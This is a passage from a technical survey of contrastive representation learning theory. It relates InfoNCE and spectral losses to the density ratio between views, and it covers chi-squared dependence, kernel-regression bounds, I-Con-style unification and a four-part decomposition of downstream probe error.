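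The comparisons between features have held up better. The experiment with saved random bits shows that, in a ResNet-18, an easy feature that augmentation doesn't change can displace a useful one. Changing the augmentation also changes which colours and shapes a network learns. But the clearest tests use features that researchers planted in small images. Nobody knows the true features for a large model trained on ordinary photographs, so researchers can't measure their cosine similarity to the network's units or count how many are missing. They can still disrupt one known property, such as colour or background, in the positive pairs and measure which abilities the encoder gains and loses.

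## What quantity do the accounts have in common?

Most of the accounts so far start from the density ratio $r(x,y)$, which compares how often two views occur as a positive pair with how often they would be paired by chance. The accounts differ in what they compute from this ratio.

| Account | What it takes from $r$ | In the four-view example |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Average of $\log r$ over positive pairs | 0.374 nats |
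| Retrieval | Ranking of items by $r$ | Best score 0.7125 |
| Redundant views | Values of $r$ at a set of landmark views | (2, 1.6, 0.2, 0.2) for view 1 |
| Spectral clustering | Eigenvalues of $r$ | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Gradient flow on the spectral loss | Early growth rates, $8\gamma_i$ | 8, 6.4, 0.8, 0.8 |

Two other accounts assume a particular form for $r$. In the latent-class model, a positive pair has probability $\sum_c \rho(c)D_c(x)D_c(y)$, so $r$ has rank at most $C$, the number of classes. In the model of Zimmermann and colleagues, where hidden factors lie on a sphere, $\log r$ is $\kappa$ times the dot product of the pair's factors, minus a constant. An encoder that outputs unit vectors can fit that form exactly.

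### How each loss fits the ratio

For InfoNCE, take an anchor $x$ and candidates $y_0,\dots,y_k$ in random order. If $y_i$ is the positive, the candidates have probability $p(y_i\mid x)\prod_{j\ne i}p(y_j)$. Dividing by $\prod_j p(y_j)$, which is the same for every $i$, leaves $r(x,y_i)$. By Bayes' rule, the chance that $y_i$ is the positive is therefore

$$\frac{r(x,y_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{k} r(x,y_j)}.$$

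Cross-entropy is lowest when the softmax gives exactly these probabilities. This requires $e^{s(x,y)}$ to be proportional to $r(x,y)$ for each anchor, so the best score is

$$s(x,y) = \log r(x,y) + c(x).$$

Van den Oord and colleagues gave this derivation in 2018 and noted that the answer does not depend on the number of negatives. $c(x)$ is arbitrary because it cancels in the softmax. But if one encoder processes both views, $s$ is symmetric, as $r$ is, so $c(x) = c(y)$ whenever $x$ and $y$ can form a pair. In some of their experiments, Johnson and colleagues removed the remaining freedom by adding a logistic loss, with a small weight, that is minimized by $r$ itself.

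The spectral loss came from a low-rank approximation of the matrix $A$. Since $A(x,y) = \sqrt{p(x)\,p(y)}\;r(x,y)$, it is also a least-squares fit to $r$:

$$L_{\text{spec}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x)^\top f(y) - r(x,y)\big)^2\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)^2\big],$$

where $x$ and $y$ are independent. As before, the best fit in $d$ dimensions keeps the $d$ leading terms, here of

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i \gamma_i\,\psi_i(x)\,\psi_i(y)$$

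and leaves a mean squared error of $\sum_{i>d}\gamma_i^2$. For the four views and $d=2$, this error is 0.02.

### The chi-squared identity

Besides mutual information, another measure of how strongly two views depend on each other is the chi-squared dependence, the mean squared distance of $r$ from 1, its value for independent views:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-1)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)^2\big] - 1.$$

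The second equality holds because $r$ averages 1 over independent pairs. To find the mean of $r^2$, square the expansion of $r$. The eigenfunctions have mean square 1 and are uncorrelated with one another, so every cross term averages to zero, and

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \gamma_i^2 - 1.$$

For the four views, the eigenvalues give $1 + 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 - 1 = 0.66$. The density ratios give the same value, since their squared distances from 1 are 1, 0.36, 0.64 and 0.64, which average 0.66.

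The identity relates the spectral loss to dependence much as the InfoNCE bound relates the InfoNCE loss to mutual information. The spectral loss cannot fall below $-(1+\chi^2)$, and its minimum reaches that value when $d$ is large enough.

$\chi^2$ can be large even when the pairs do not reveal the classes. If the two views in a pair are drawn independently from the same class, and there are ten classes that do not overlap, ten eigenvalues are 1, the rest are 0 and $\chi^2$ is 9. If each of 50,000 photographs has views that no other photograph can produce, and the two views in a pair are independent given the photograph, $\chi^2$ is 49,999. Almost all of that dependence concerns which photograph a view came from.

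### Where the equivalence ends

Both losses have the same target, but real encoders can seldom reach it, and minimizing each loss then gives a different approximation. The table shows the best fits to the four-view ratios.

| | Same view | Other view of the class | View of the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| True density ratio | 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Spectral loss, two dimensions | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
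| Spectral loss, unit vectors | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| InfoNCE, unit vectors, $\tau = 1$ | 1.82 | 1.66 | 0.26 |
| InfoNCE, unit vectors, $\tau = 0.2$ | 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The spectral loss does badly with unit vectors because their dot product cannot exceed 1. InfoNCE puts the dot product inside an exponential, so the limit on its learned ratio depends on the temperature $\tau$. Whiteley shows that this ratio must lie between $e^{-2/\tau}$ and $e^{2/\tau}$. For any one anchor, the largest learned ratio is also at most $e^{2/\tau}$ times the smallest. At $\tau = 1$ this allows a factor of 7.4, but the four views need a factor of 10. An exact fit becomes possible once $\tau$ is lowered to about 0.83.

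A ratio of zero has a logarithm of minus infinity, which no temperature above zero can produce. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), a study of image and text encoders, avoids this problem by assuming that every image has some chance of occurring with every text. Pairs made by augmenting photographs rarely satisfy that assumption.

Limiting the number of dimensions also affects the losses differently. With 50,000 photographs whose views never overlap, a spectral encoder with 128 dimensions can fit 128 of 50,000 equal eigenvalues, or 0.26% of the mean square of $r$. An InfoNCE encoder of the same size could place the photographs at random points on the sphere, and at $\tau = 0.05$ the softmax over all 50,000 would give the right photograph more than 99.9% of the probability. The exponential of a low-rank function can have very high rank, so the eigenvalues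 of $r$ do not determine how many dimensions InfoNCE needs.

*Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) instead works with $\log r$, the pointwise mutual information. It shows that the error of a $d$-dimensional dot product depends on $d$ and on how quickly the eigenvalues of $\log r$ shrink. The paper leaves the case of cosine similarity, which SimCLR uses, as an open problem.

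### Contrastive learning as kernel regression

*Understanding Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning via RKHS Approximation and Regression* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats pretraining and the linear probe as two stages of one regression problem. It assumes that the target for a photograph is the average, over its views, of some function $g$ that changes little from one view to another. Such targets belong to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a set of functions with a norm that is large for functions that are hard to express with the kernel. The kernel is a density ratio between photographs, and it has the same nonzero eigenvalues $\gamma_i$ as the ratio between views. Pretraining approximates this space from unlabelled data, and the probe then fits the regression inside it.

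Their error bound has one part for the approximation and one for the finite number of labels. The approximation part is

$$\frac{9\,t^2\,(t+\varepsilon)}{(1-t^2)(1-\varepsilon)}\,B^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is half the mean squared change in $g$ between views, relative to its mean square, and $B^2$ limits the mean square of the target. The trace gap $t^2$ measures how much of the leading eigenvalues the encoder misses, and it is at least $\gamma_{d+1}$. For the four views and the best two-dimensional encoder, the formula gives 0.52. Always predicting zero has an error of 0.8, and the true error is zero.

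The bound contains no complexity measure for the encoder and holds for any architecture. This is compatible with the argument by Saunshi and colleagues that guarantees must depend on the architecture when views hardly overlap. For example, with 50,000 photographs whose views never overlap, $\gamma_{129}$ is 1, so a 128-dimensional encoder has $t \ge 1$ and the theorem does not apply. When the theorem does apply, the bound depends on the encoder's quality through $t$. Zhai and colleagues bound $t$ from unlabelled data, but only for an encoder that finds the leading eigenfunctions of the training sample exactly.

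The framework also predicts that augmentation of intermediate strength should work best. Stronger augmentation lowers the augmentation complexity $\kappa$, which reduces the part of the bound due to finite labels, but if it is too strong, the target changes too much between views. $\kappa^2$ is 1 plus the largest chi-squared divergence of any photograph's distribution of views from the distribution of all views. It is 2 for the four views, with the six latent classes as photographs, and 50,000 for the non-overlapping photographs.

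$\kappa^2$ depends on how an augmentation hides information as well as how much it hides. For inputs of 20 random signs, hiding each coordinate with probability 0.5 gives $\kappa^2 = 1.5^{20} \approx 3{,}300$, while hiding a block of ten coordinates gives at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Both numbers grow exponentially with input length, and Zhai and colleagues name this growth as the main limitation of their theory.

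Zhai and colleagues tested the prediction on language models trained to fill in hidden words. Test accuracy peaked with 15% of words hidden for matching questions to answers, and with 40% for film reviews. This fits the predicted optimum between weak and strong augmentation. However, the models were not contrastive, and the whole network was fine-tuned instead of fitting a probe.

### One equation for many losses

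Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025), in *I-Con*, cover more than 23 methods with a single loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid i)\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\mid i)\big)\Big].$$

$p(j\mid i)$ is the probability that item $j$ is a neighbour of item $i$ according to the data, and $q(j\mid i)$ is the same probability according to the learned representation. In SimCLR, $p$ determines which item is the positive, and $q$ is the softmax. If $p$ instead depends on distances between the original inputs, the equation gives SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. If $j$ ranges over classes, the equation gives supervised classification. For positive pairs, dividing $p(j\mid i)$ by the overall frequency of $j$ gives the density ratio again.

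Some methods fit the equation only after changes, such as removing VICReg's penalty on correlated features or adding an entropy penalty to k-means. We also can't tell from the equation which $p$ will lead to useful features.

It is useful in practice because it suggests ways to transfer techniques between fields. Alshammari and colleagues mixed $p$ with a uniform distribution, to allow for collisions, and extended it to neighbours of neighbours. Mixing in a share $\alpha$ of the uniform distribution turns the density ratio $r$ into $(1-\alpha)r + \alpha$, so no ratio is zero. Averaging one-step and two-step neighbours replaces each eigenvalue $\gamma$ by $(\gamma+\gamma^2)/2$. In the four-view example, this raises the ratio of the class eigenvalue to the eigenvalues within classes from 8 to 13.

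They used these changes to cluster ImageNet photographs without labels, starting from the features of three pretrained vision transformers. Compared with their own baseline, the complete method raised accuracy from 55.5% to 57.8% for the smallest network, from 63.0% to 64.8% for the middle one and from 65.7% to 67.5% for the largest. In the abstract, they claim an 8% improvement over the previous best method. The results table shows gains of 1.0 and 6.1 percentage points over that method for the two smaller networks, and lists no result for it on the largest.

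*Beyond I-Con* (Shone, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the KL divergence with other measures of the difference between $p$ and $q$. All of them are zero only when $p = q$, so they would have the same optimum if an encoder could match $p$ exactly, but in practice their results differed. In supervised contrastive training on CIFAR-10, a linear probe reached 90.0% with KL, 90.8% with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and 83.2% with total variation. Yet total variation gave the best clustering of ImageNet for the two larger networks, so knowing the common target is not enough to choose a loss.

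Other unifying work concerns methods without negatives. *Contextures* (2025) proves that the spectral contrastive loss and a non-contrastive loss recover the same leading functions, and *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (2026) makes a similar connection for BYOL. These results support the view that positive pairs matter more than the presence of negatives, at least for encoders that reach the minimum of their loss.

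### Four sources of downstream error

The density ratio describes only the target of training. To see what else affects accuracy, let $E(f)$ be the error of the best linear probe on encoder $f$, and compare four encoders. All have $d$ outputs:

- $f_r$ minimises the contrastive risk among all possible functions.
- $f_{\mathcal F}$ minimises it among the functions that the architecture can express.
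- $f_n$ minimises the training loss within the same architecture.
- $\hat f$ is the encoder that training actually returns.

Then

$$E(\hat f) = E(f_r) + \big[E(f_{\mathcal F})-E(f_r)\big] + \big[E(f_n)-E(f_{\mathcal F})\big] + \big[E(\hat f)-E(f_n)\big].$$

The four parts come from a mismatch between labels and pairs, the limits of the encoder class, finite data, and incomplete optimisation. Fitting the probe to a limited number of labels adds further finite-data error.

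| Part of the error | Accounts that address it | What their bounds depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and pairs | Latent classes, redundancy, spectral clustering, kernel regression | How often labels change between views, and the eigenvalues of $r$ |
| Encoder class | Inductive-bias and approximation theorems | Which functions the network can express |
| Finite data | Rademacher complexity, PAC-Bayes | Sample size, and the size of the class or the distance from the prior |
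| Optimisation | Gradient dynamics | Learning times, initial weights and the network's kernel |

The identity is exact, but when there are several minimisers, its parts depend on which one we choose. In Saunshi and colleagues' artificial task, $E(f_r)$ is 0% for one optimal encoder and 50% for the other. The parts after $E(f_r)$ can be negative, because an architecture can exclude useless encoders, and stopping early can preserve features that further training would remove.

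Complexity measures and PAC-Bayes bounds address only finite data because they limit the difference between the contrastive risk and the training loss. Neither the risk nor the loss involves downstream labels, so reassigning the labels at random would leave every term in the bound unchanged, while the probe's error might rise to chance. The bounds also take the training loss as given. If the network is too small or training stops too soon, the loss and the bound are both high, but we can't tell from the bound which of the two happened. The same methods can bound a classifier's error from labelled examples, but that bound also addresses only finite data.

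### What chaining the bounds loses

An end-to-end guarantee has to combine bounds on the separate parts. HaoChen and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee does this for the spectral loss, but it assumes that the encoder class contains a minimiser of the contrastive risk and that training minimises the loss exactly, which sets two of the parts to zero.

Converting contrastive risk to probe error multiplies the error from finite unlabelled data by a factor of order $d^3/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the $\lfloor 3d/4\rfloor$-th and $d$-th eigenvalues. Since $\Delta$ is at most 1, the factor is at least about 74,000 for $d = 42$. If the views of different photographs never overlap, all the leading eigenvalues are 1, so $\Delta$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

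Switching from squared to absolute error adds further slack. Johnson and colleagues' bound on the absolute error contains the square root of their bound on the squared error, which turns the 0.22 for the four views into 0.47. Each step assumes its own worst case, even if no single encoder and task could produce all of them together.

A chain of upper bounds also loses the benefit of negative terms. In Saunshi and colleagues' artificial task, the linear encoder had a higher contrastive loss than the two-layer network but was much more accurate. A bound that increases with the contrastive risk ranks the two in the wrong order.

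Finally, the steps must concern the same encoder and loss. The numerical certificates of van Elst and Ghoshdastidar apply to InfoNCE with unit vectors and randomly drawn weights, whereas the spectral guarantee applies to the minimiser of a different loss with vectors of any length. We therefore cannot insert the certificates into the guarantee, even though they share a density ratio.

### Measuring the parts instead of bounding them

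Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, estimated a similar decomposition for 169 image encoders, contrastive and otherwise. To isolate the error from pretraining on finite data, they tested a probe on two sets of photographs that it had not been trained on, one of which had been used to pretrain the encoder. The difference in error was small. The error due to the limits of the architecture, which they estimated from the training error of a supervised network of the same design, was negligible.

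Until about 2019, the largest source of error was features that a linear probe could not use. This error includes the effects of both incomplete optimisation and the mismatch between labels and pairs, which Dubois and colleagues did not separate. After SimCLR, the largest source was fitting the probe to a limited number of labels. The bounds on the contrastive generalisation gap therefore concern a source of error that was already small in these encoders. Dubois and colleagues trained only 14 of the encoders themselves and warn that the selection may be biased.

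The decomposition also explains why the best encoder depends on the number of labels. With all the ImageNet labels, a wide ResNet-50 trained with SwAV, a method based on clustering, reached 76% and a vision transformer trained with MSN reached 74%. With three labelled photographs per class, the ResNet reached 37% and the transformer 63%.
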